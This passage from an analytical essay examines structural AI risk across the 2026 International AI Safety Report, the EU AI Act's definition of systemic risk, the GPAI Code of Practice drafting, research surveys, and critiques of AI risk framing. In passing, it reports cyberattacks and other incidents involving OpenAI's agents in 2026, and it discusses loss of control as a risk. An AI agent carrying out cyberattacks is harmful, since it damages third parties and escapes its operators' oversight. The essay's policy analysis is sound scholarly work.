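| Human autonomy | No | Yes |

In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio explains that after extensive consultation the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Scientists understand these risks least, so a careful review of the evidence is most useful there. He also wanted the report to complement a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is reasonable because many organisations can study pollution or copyright, but few can judge whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

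In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues say that the 2025 edition also covered "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The list is not exhaustive, but it notably omits market concentration. The general reason for narrowing the report does not fit market concentration well, because market concentration also arises at the frontier. In 2025, Bengio attributed this concentration largely to the expense of building the most advanced models, which could run to hundreds of millions of dollars. Large companies could spread that cost over more customers and use those customers' data to improve their next models. Three companies controlled 67 per cent of cloud computing. According to the 2026 edition, the cost of developing the most advanced models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

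The labour market stayed on the list, although some of the evidence concerns fairly ordinary uses of AI, such as customers replacing freelance writers with chatbots. A defender could say that more capable AI would make both job losses and market concentration much worse.

The 2026 chapter on risk management keeps part of the old section on concentration. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model could spread to every hospital, bank or school that relies on it. In 2025, Bengio had also warned that "a few companies will likely dominate decision-making" about AI, and that a few companies or governments could use AI for censorship and control. The 2026 discussion of single points of failure covers shared faults but not who makes the decisions. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still lists "concentration of power" among the wider impacts that the report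 reviews, though the table of contents has no section on it.

The new section on human autonomy does not fill this gap, because it deals with people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. For example, people who rely on AI may think less critically or trust its answers too readily, and a small share of those who use AI companions show signs of growing loneliness. These are real concerns about individuals' minds and habits, but this idea of autonomy, like the measure that Sharma and colleagues used, barely addresses whether people can influence their employer or government.

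The 2026 edition is more structural than the table shows, because Bengio and colleagues also discuss structural causes of other risks. On loss of control, they write that economic incentives and strategic pressure influence where companies deploy AI, and that companies may skimp on safeguards that take time to build. Elsewhere they discuss competition, harm to third parties and unclear legal liability. These passages largely answer the objection about causes.

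Both editions also partly answer the objection about necessity. In 2025, Bengio wrote that AI "does not happen to us" and that people's choices determine its future. The 2026 edition adds that institutions can steer AI towards creating new work for people instead of automating existing work. That treats the direction of the technology as a choice, which Dafoe's theory mostly does not.

But competition appears mainly as a reason why other dangers are hard to manage. The list of risks includes cyberattacks and job losses, but not the power of the companies that build AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first edition from the engineering field of system safety, praised that edition for pointing out fundamental problems in the dominant approaches to AI safety. The second edition, published a year later, covered fewer of the subjects that had made the first one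 broad.

### How "systemic" came to describe a model

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models. In finance, by contrast, the term usually means the danger that one failure will spread until the whole system is in trouble.

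Under this definition, the harm can extend across society but must come from the capabilities of the most powerful models. The word "systemic" therefore refers to the effects, not to causes such as competition. The Act then uses the term to classify products, placing extra duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

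The Act works this way largely because a law has to specify who must do what. Legislators can require a company to test its model and fine it for failing to, but they cannot fine a pattern of competition. The narrow definition therefore handles the objection about responsibility better than a structural one, because it identifies a company that has to answer for the risk, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche analogy does not.

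Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Bengio knew both meanings well because he also helped draft the EU's Code of Practice. So did Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the report's 2025 edition, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to both editions.

### The list of risks in the Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to a survey on their first draft.

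The law firm DLA Piper summarised the list of risks in the code's first draft. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) shortened the list, and the drafters shortened it again before publishing the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Version | Main list of systemic risks |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
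| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of "loss of human oversight", and only illegal discrimination covered |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moves to an optional list |
| Final chapter, July 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

In the second draft, the drafters explained how they had chosen the risks. They considered the legal definition and the nature of each risk, such as how fast it could cause harm and whether anyone could reverse it. They also considered whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether the company that provides the model can assess it, and whether anybody has already shown that such an assessment is possible.

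Market concentration was already a recognized risk. The drafters named the interim version of the international report among the documents they had in mind, and that version warned about concentration. Yet they put single points of failure and economic stability on a secondary list. These risks were probably hard to assess, since tests of a model cannot measure how heavily an economy relies on a few suppliers.

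The third practical question favours risks for which tests already exist. AI companies have spent years building tests for cyberattacks and weapons, partly for their own safety frameworks, so these risks easily qualify. Nobody has a comparable test for a company's political influence. The drafters were open about this in December 2024. The appendix to the final chapter still refers to international approaches, but it no longer includes the two questions about assessment. The final text presents four risks and a legal definition without the practical judgements that helped to select those risks. Jasanoff described this process when she wrote that preferences become invisible once they enter a method.

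### What companies and civil society asked for

Companies and campaigners asked the drafters for different things. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share, commented on the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024). It asked for risks grounded in evidence and warned against judging a model without its context. A submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, complained that parts of the text were too complex and went beyond the Act. It argued that these provisions would use up limited resources for managing risk without clear benefit.

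The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wanted the longer list restored. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the drafters read the Act too narrowly by counting only risks that result directly from a model's most advanced capabilities. The Act's preamble mentions discrimination and privacy. CDT also cites research on prejudice against African American English, which found that larger models could understand the dialect better and still be more prejudiced against its speakers. If so, discrimination can result from advanced capabilities and could therefore count even under the drafters' reading.

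The drafters had already said that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT reviewed those laws and found gaps. The Act's rules on discrimination mostly apply to finished AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, rather than the models inside them. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its law on digital markets covers only companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Small businesses that build on a model would therefore have to find and correct biases that the model's provider understands much better.

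CDT also called the draft an outlier, because the 2025 edition of the international report had listed privacy and the environment as systemic risks. Eleven months later, the next edition dropped both. The drafters and their critics both appealed to international agreement about which risks matter, but its content depended on decisions by a fairly small group of experts, some of whom worked on both documents.

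CDT thus raises the objection about definitions in practical form, but it argues from fundamental rights and does not use the structural perspective.

### What the final chapter requires

Under the final chapter, companies must always assess the four risks on the main list. They write scenarios for each risk, estimate its size and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards and assess it again.

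For everything else, companies begin with a list of examples in an appendix, including discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and "concentration of power". The last of these is a gain for structural analysts, since the second draft did not name it. But companies only have to consider these examples, and then decide which are systemic risks under the legal definition.

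Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's hospitals use one company's model to schedule treatment. The company has to consider what would happen if the model failed everywhere at once. It could argue that hospitals would depend just as much on an older, weaker program, so the danger is not specific to advanced capabilities. If that argument succeeds, the company need not analyse the danger further. A regulator might answer that the hospitals chose this model because no weaker one was good enough. The definition does not clearly settle the matter. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, who asks whether companies will exploit such ambiguities.

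The drafters had good reasons for much of this. They had no authority to change the definition, which legislators had already written. A company that faces a large fine needs to know exactly what it must do, and four well-described risks are clearer than twenty vague ones. The Commission's AI Office also wanted "systemic risk" to mean the same thing for companies that did not sign the Code. Finally, a company is a poor judge of its own market power because it has a reason to understate that power and lacks its rivals' data. A competition authority can demand evidence from the whole market.

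These reasons justify keeping market concentration off a list of tests for companies to run, but they are less convincing for discrimination. Companies can test a model for bias, and the drafters included discrimination in December 2024 under criteria that covered whether companies could assess it, so measurability does not explain why they removed it. They removed it because they read the Act narrowly and were confident that other laws would address discrimination.

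The drafting process was still more open than constructivists might expect. The drafters published successive versions, explained changes and invited criticism, and the final appendix mentions the environment, which CDT had found missing from the third draft. Outsiders could influence the examples, but they did not get discrimination back onto the main list, and nobody in the process could change the definition.

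### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

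On 24 August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

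The Commission has also opened a channel for any person or organisation to report a suspected breach, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This gives the public some say in how the Commission enforces the rules. But a complaint has to allege that a company broke a rule, so it is of little use to someone who thinks the list of risks is wrong.

高 also reports that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many of its protections against discrimination. These rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems inside regulated products from August 2028. The drafters could not have known about the delay in March 2025, when they moved discrimination to the optional list partly because those rules would cover it. Data protection and ordinary discrimination law still apply in the meantime, but for at least 16 months the Commission can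 enforce the rules on models while some of the protections the drafters relied on are not yet in force.

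## What AI safety researchers study, by literature counts and surveys

Researchers who had written about structural risk helped produce the International AI Safety Report, but they may not be typical of their field. The reply to constructivists is that AI safety researchers in general no longer hold the narrow technical view of 2016. Literature counts and surveys can test this claim, as long as we distinguish what researchers believe from what they publish and what their employers fund. A researcher may think competition is the greatest danger and still write about software faults because she trained in that area or her company hired her to work on it.

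### Published safety papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to see whether safety research is mainly about existential risk. On 1 November 2023 they searched two academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then read and filtered the whole set.

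The review sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning mislabelled or unusual data that leads a system to make mistakes. Others included adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input to fool the system, and unsafe exploration, in which a system does damage while learning by trial and error. All eight types concern how an AI system behaves or how people specify, monitor and control it, rather than competition between developers, weak regulation or concentrated power. The closest research to those topics examines whether a system is safe in the wider setting where people use it, and the review places this under lack of control.

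In a later summary, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that roughly two thirds of the papers propose or test concrete techniques for reducing a risk. Only a very small fraction deal explicitly with extinction. Some critics are therefore right to call this literature technical, but those who think safety researchers mostly write about extinction are wrong about it.

However, the review's method made it likely to find mostly technical research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. A historian's paper on arms races could fail that test even if it discussed safety at length. The two also adapted their eight types from an earlier DeepMind list, and they acknowledge leaving out online forums and most preprints. Much of the structural writing discussed so far appeared on forums, in Lawfare or after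 November 2023. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research was still largely technical four years after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, but it cannot show how much structural work people were publishing elsewhere.

### The AI Risk Repository

Published lists of risks are broader. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 entries from 74 classifications of AI risk. They started with 43 documents and later added 31 that experts had recommended, making the last additions in 2025. They sorted the entries into 24 kinds of risk, some of which appear below.

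| Kind of risk | Share of all entries | Share of documents that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 41% |
| Governance failure | 4% | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |
| Harmful interactions between AI systems | 3% | 7% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 7% | 49% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |

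Concentrated power, governance failure and competition together make up about 9 per cent of the entries. That figure probably understates how seriously authors take these risks, since an author might mention the AI race once and then list ten separate software faults. The share of documents that include each risk is a better guide. Two fifths include concentrated power, but only about a fifth include competition, the standard example of a structural cause.

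The repository also reflects the views of people who write lists of AI risks, many of whom are not safety researchers. Its sources include Critch and Russell's taxonomy, two versions of the international report, and documents from IBM and the insurer Allianz. Safety researchers also differ in the risks they list. The risks taken from a 2023 survey of alignment research led from Peking University were all faults and limitations of AI systems, while those from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks, published the same year, also included social and economic harms.

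Slattery and colleagues also classified each risk by cause. They attributed 38 per cent of the risks to human decisions or actions and 42 per cent to those of AI systems, and put the remaining 20 per cent under "other". The scheme has no category for markets or institutions, so a race between companies has to go under "human" or "other". Most of the database therefore falls under the two options, a person or a system, that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is a simplification, because many risks arise from interactions between people and AI systems.

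The repository classifies each risk as its original author presented it. This is sensible in a review, but it means that risks missing from the earlier lists are missing from the repository too. The paper also recommends its 24 kinds of risk to companies as a checklist and to regulators as a way to make vague legal references to "risk" concrete. A list of dangers that experts have already named could therefore help determine which dangers officials look for, which is what worries constructivists about definitions.

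### What companies and universities publish

An organisation's papers give some idea of what it pays people to do, though none of these studies measures research budgets. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability.

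The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16 per cent against 12), but they increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came to depend on universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. These appeared in 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 per cent of the universities'.

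Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product harms customers, and outsiders cannot easily find such evidence because the company holds the usage data. They also blame the influence of ideas about existential risk, which direct attention to the model itself. The incentive explanation is plausible, but the comparison supports it only weakly, because universities do not sell chatbots and their share was just two percentage points higher. Lack of data may have held academics back. Giving some of them access would test this, by showing whether they then took up these subjects.

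The paper's title is misleading for anyone looking for structural research. Strauss and colleagues define governance research as "technical and applied safety and reliability research", covering models before and after release. Their high-risk areas do not include competition, market power or regulation, and their "commercial" area covers only advertising, marketing, hiring and recruiting. They attribute the field's priorities to incentives but did not count how many of its papers study incentives.

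The citation figures suggest that employers' choices about what to study matter more than the number of papers implies. Other researchers cited the companies' generative AI papers 78 times on average, compared with 22 times for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the six universities. The most cited papers on the subject largely reflect what a few companies chose to study.

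### What researchers believe

Surveys support the reply better than publications do. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Sam Clarke later co-wrote the forum post that tried to clarify structural risk.

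The survey's scenarios included a war made worse by AI and a gradual loss of control over the future because AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people wanted. The other three were a single hostile superintelligence, several AI systems seeking influence, and deliberate misuse. On average, respondents considered all the options about equally likely, although individuals disagreed strongly. The two scenarios closest to the structural perspective thus received roughly a third of the probability, only a year after the Lawfare article. Earlier surveys had mostly questioned AI experts in general, as *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* observes, so this one is better evidence of views within the safety field.

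Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated the repository's 24 kinds of risk for severity over five years, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy.

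| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competition makes up 1 per cent of the entries in the repository, yet these experts rated it just as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. Both studies use the same categories, so the contrast is fairly good evidence that experts worry about structural causes more than their lists of risks suggest.

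The survey's method may explain some of the worry. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people who study competition may be unusually alarmed by it. Each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. But every expert could also choose three main concerns from the full list. Concentration of power came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, so concern about it extends beyond specialists.

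The experts assigned responsibility more readily than the word "structural" might suggest. For nearly every risk, they gave high responsibility scores to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable but at most moderately responsible. One expert wrote that holding affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability", which is close to Elish's complaint about operators who absorb the blame. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up with none of them, and they want developers and governing bodies to keep most of it.

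This only partly supports the reply to the objection about responsibility, because each score combined an actor's duty to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A regulator could score highly because it has the power to act, even if it had done nothing wrong.

The survey gives the reply very little support on definitions. The experts could explain their ratings, but they rated only the 24 kinds of risk that Saeri and colleagues gave them, which came from earlier lists. Their ratings then became advice about which risks to put first. Saeri and colleagues saw the limits of this approach when they asked about harm to AI systems themselves. Several experts struggled to apply definitions of harm that covered people and institutions, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

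### Who counts as a safety researcher

The panel included policy advisers and risk managers as well as AI researchers, so it represents the safety field only if the field is defined broadly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of a different group, 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security. A commenter pointed out that people who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such an event. The median respondent gave a 25 per cent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but because the question combined the two outcomes, we cannot tell how many respondents feared a gradual, structural loss of power.

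*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers AI experts more generally. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety, and those who knew least about safety were also the least concerned. Including these experts would make the typical researcher look more narrowly technical, though many of them would not claim to work on safety.

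In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 self-identified researchers in AI safety and ethics. About a third (32) described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which covers work on values and ethics. These figures do not give the field's true proportions, because the team recruited mainly through one interdisciplinary conference and sought out people from underrepresented areas when necessary.

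In their study, the technical researchers tended to place less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. Some of them, though, criticised their own side's reliance on single numerical scores. Respondents also named a lack of time, money and access to participants as the main practical obstacles. Some of the social scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted in the field have joined it, but many of their technical colleagues still doubt the value of their methods.

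How structural the field looks depends heavily on whether governance research counts as part of it. Suppose the 383 papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review are the technical core, none of them is structural, and half of all governance papers deal with competition, regulation or power. Adding governance papers then raises the structural share.

| Governance papers added | Structural papers | Structural share of the total |
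|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 50 | 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 17% |
| 400 | 200 | 26% |

The governance figures are invented, because none of these studies counts governance papers the same way as technical ones. Adding papers from Strauss and colleagues' collection would probably change the share much less, because most of what they call governance research is about alignment, testing and other technical subjects.

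A defender of the field can cite the last row of the table and a critic the first, but the 383 technical papers are the same in every row. The evidence suggests that a structural branch grew alongside a largely unchanged technical one, which fits better than the reply's suggestion that technical researchers changed their approach. Technical researchers may well have changed their minds about what is dangerous, but their published work shows little sign of it.

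The meaning of "safety" has changed too. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from a common definition in safety engineering, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that people discussing AI have stretched the word to cover systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms to mental wellbeing. They compare this to "bullying", which once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children and now also covers shunning a colleague at work.

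Fearnley and Habli make a conceptual argument and offer no count, so they cannot say how common the wider usage is. But if they are right, some of the field's apparent broadening comes from applying the word "safety" to more kinds of harm, which researchers can do without looking at more kinds of cause. An engineer may decide that discrimination is a safety problem and still look for its source only in the training data, without asking why the company released the model before anyone had checked it.

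### Incentives taken as given

Even a perfect count of structural papers would not settle the objection about necessity. The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues and Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay on the US–China race would both count as work on competition, but only the essay questions the race itself. A paper advising a company on how to stay ahead safely would also count, even if it took the race for granted.

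Telling such papers apart would require reading each one and recording whether it says who could change the incentives and recommends that they do so. None of these counts does this, though an ethnography of the safety community and a review of 81 papers on existential risk look more closely at how researchers reason.

Saeri and colleagues' survey indirectly suggests that experts do not regard the danger from competition as fixed. When the experts assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, they cut their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities, weapons or concentrated power. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague. Some experts may have imagined an agreement to slow down, and others better safety tests for companies that go on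 racing as hard as before.

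## Recent critiques of AI risk framing and whether they address structural work

Structural research developed alongside a technical literature that changed little, so a critic can describe most of the safety field correctly and still miss the structural work that the reply to constructivist critiques relies on. Six critiques published between 2023 and 2026 show how often this happens.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2023) wrote the earliest of these critiques, *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and asked for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI as part of the society that uses it. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp (2024), attacks the definitions and methods of people who study human extinction. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the safety community itself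 in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos about AI in *The Stories We Govern By*, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argued that much criticism of AI works as a decoy that helps the industry.

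| Critique | Main target | Contact with structural work |
|---|---|---|
| Lazar and Nelson | The technical safety agenda | Ask for work of a similar kind |
| Cremer and Kemp | Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and their followers | Discuss Dafoe's 2015 theory |
| Ahmed and colleagues | How the safety community produces knowledge | Study the community that produces much of it |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | One manifesto from each of three camps | Cite Dafoe and Krueger in passing, as defenders of precaution |
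| Bareis and colleagues | Peer-reviewed papers on AI and extinction | Look for social conditions and find almost none |
| Vertesi and colleagues | AI companies, their investors and critics who help them unawares | Cite neither the Lawfare article nor *Gradual Disempowerment* |

Cremer and Kemp, Oldenburg and Papyshev, and Bareis and colleagues also omit the Lawfare article. Omitting one article proves little, so a better test is how much of each argument holds when applied to structural work.

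### Criticism that structural work already meets

Lazar and Nelson were right about most of the field in 2023, when peer-reviewed safety research was still largely technical. Their complaint about narrowness does not apply to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who had called for historians and social scientists four years earlier. Lazar later came close to the structural view. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, he said that the best hope for setting goals such as safety was to combine technical work with an understanding of "incentive structures and power relations". The structural view has more difficulty with the question in the editorial's title, "AI safety on whose terms?", because an analyst can study incentives thoroughly without letting anyone else choose the terms.

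Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 for papers that linked AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 233, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 81 after screening the abstracts and then the full papers. They asked how each paper defined AI, how it estimated the timing and probability of disaster, and which material, institutional and economic conditions it discussed. Many papers compared AI with human minds or calculated the chance of a catastrophe. Almost none discussed who owns AI or what infrastructure it needs. One exception compared the corporate economy to a superintelligence whose only goal is a return on capital.

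This is good evidence about academic writing on extinction but weak evidence about structural work, much of which appeared in Lawfare or on forums that these databases do not cover. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics also seem to publish elsewhere.

They conclude that a loss of control over AI is more of a speculative "wishful worry" than a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise. That does not follow from their findings. A paper that ignores competition may understate the danger as easily as exaggerate it, since companies that skip safety tests to beat a rival make a loss of control more likely. Structural accounts supply the conditions that such papers leave out, and these can strengthen the case for concern. The search also ended about two years before the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, and the danger is now less speculative than it was then.

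One question in the review's checklist for readers does apply to structural work, namely whether authors or their employers have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. It applies to Dafoe because he works for Google DeepMind.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared what three texts assume about the future, the social order, science, and people's power to change course: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with marginalised communities. They found determinism in all three, including the text by the critics at DAIR. MIRI expects extinction unless governments act, Andreessen expects prosperity unless regulators interfere, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities organise against it.

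But each of these predictions contains an "unless". A doctor who warns a smoker about cancer is not a determinist, and someone who thought the outcome was fixed would have little reason to write a manifesto. The charge of determinism also fits the racing model poorly, because the risk in that model depends on how many teams compete and how much they dislike one another. It has more force against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that anyone who resists the pressure to automate will eventually lose out to those who don't.

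As a remedy, Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to try out rules on a small scale, learn from harms that have already happened, and give victims better ways to get redress. They leave open whether this would work for a catastrophe that left no chance to try again.

### Criticism that carries over

Cremer and Kemp, who had both worked at research centres on existential risk, criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. Its followers believe that technologically enhanced successors could live far better lives than ours, that a universe with more happy lives is a better one, and that the distant future should often decide what we do now. The large number of possible future lives then dominates the argument. One low estimate puts the number of people who could still live on Earth at 10¹⁶. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion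 lives, more than the number of people alive today.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not rely on the techno-utopian approach. The harms they discuss, such as nuclear war, monopoly and the loss of privacy, are bad by ordinary standards, so a reader can reject that approach and still accept their article.

Cremer and Kemp's argument about definitions is harder to answer. Bostrom counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential for desirable development as an existential catastrophe, so an analyst has to decide which futures are desirable before identifying the risks. Cremer and Kemp point out that his definition would count a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues face a similar difficulty with relative disempowerment. Someone who cares mainly about welfare might accept a comfortable life with little power that someone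 who cares about self-government would think terrible. Expertise in AI does not qualify anyone to choose between these views, and Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate on such choices.

They also criticize Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition. They consider it more sophisticated than ordinary determinism but think it also leads researchers to stop asking whether to halt a dangerous technology. Their counterexample is weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty banned hostile uses, and further research seems to have declined. Dafoe could accept this example, because his theory allows for coordination between states, and changing the weather may never have offered much of an advantage.

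Another of their examples is a bigger problem for Dafoe. Early in the industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners chose steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many desperate people needed work. Dafoe could call cheap labour a competitive advantage, but that would mean competition favoured the machine that gave owners more power over workers, even though it was the worse source of energy.

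The complaint that researchers will not consider stopping is out of date. MIRI now wants governments to halt or strictly limit AI development, and Lifland has proposed that the United States pause AI research. The reply that the critics describe an earlier field is correct on this point. Cremer and Kemp did know of alternative approaches to existential risk, but considered them marginal. One, from 2018, had 24 citations in 2021, compared with 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers, which dated from 2002 and 2013 and so had had more time to collect citations.

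Cremer and Kemp also warn that measures against catastrophe can be dangerous. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear cameras and microphones so that the authorities could stop anyone from building a weapon that might destroy civilisation. Structural analysts want something much milder, a rule that binds all competitors, but somebody would still have to inspect data centres in many countries and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat monitoring as a practical problem of cooperation. Cremer and Kemp's warning gives them a reason to ask who would control the inspectors.

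Ahmed and colleagues focus more on the people who hold theories of risk than on the theories themselves. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one safety community. These groups share an interest in existential risk, the distant future and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The community recruits members and produces knowledge through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and these activities reinforce one another.

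Much structural work also appeared on the community's forums, including posts by Clarke and Whittlestone, Krueger, and Critch. An objection to how forum members decide what counts as knowledge therefore applies to these posts too. But a claim isn't false because of where it was published, and forum posts also included disagreement and self-doubt. Shah challenged Krueger's vocabulary, and Clarke doubted his own. The objection would be stronger if someone identified good arguments that forum members had shut out.

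Vertesi and colleagues make the most radical argument of the six, drawing on earlier research in sociology, communication and STS. They describe AI as a project by which investors and companies build networks of wealth and power, and name five decoys that draw attention away from it:

- arguing about what AI really is
- treating AI as inevitable
- debating which jobs it will disrupt
- trying to make it safe
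- regulating the technology instead of the market

Researchers turn safety into a decoy, even if they don't intend to, when they focus on technical details and particular uses and ignore who is gaining power.

This argument exposes a gap in the racing model, in which Armstrong and colleagues treat the teams as separate rivals. Vertesi and colleagues point out that Microsoft both supports OpenAI and competes with it, and that even new AI companies depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for money and computing power. They add that talk of competition itself helps companies, because managers can use it to make staff work faster and it raises market values.

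Suppose two teams buy large stakes in each other, so that each gains something if the other wins, and their enmity falls from 1 to 0.7. If neither team knows anything about capabilities and μ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 29 per cent. This is an improvement in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues even suggested merging teams. Vertesi and colleagues would think it made matters worse, because two companies would now share control of the technology and its profits. A structural analyst could add ownership to the model, but would still need a reason to care about concentrated power when the risk of disaster is falling.

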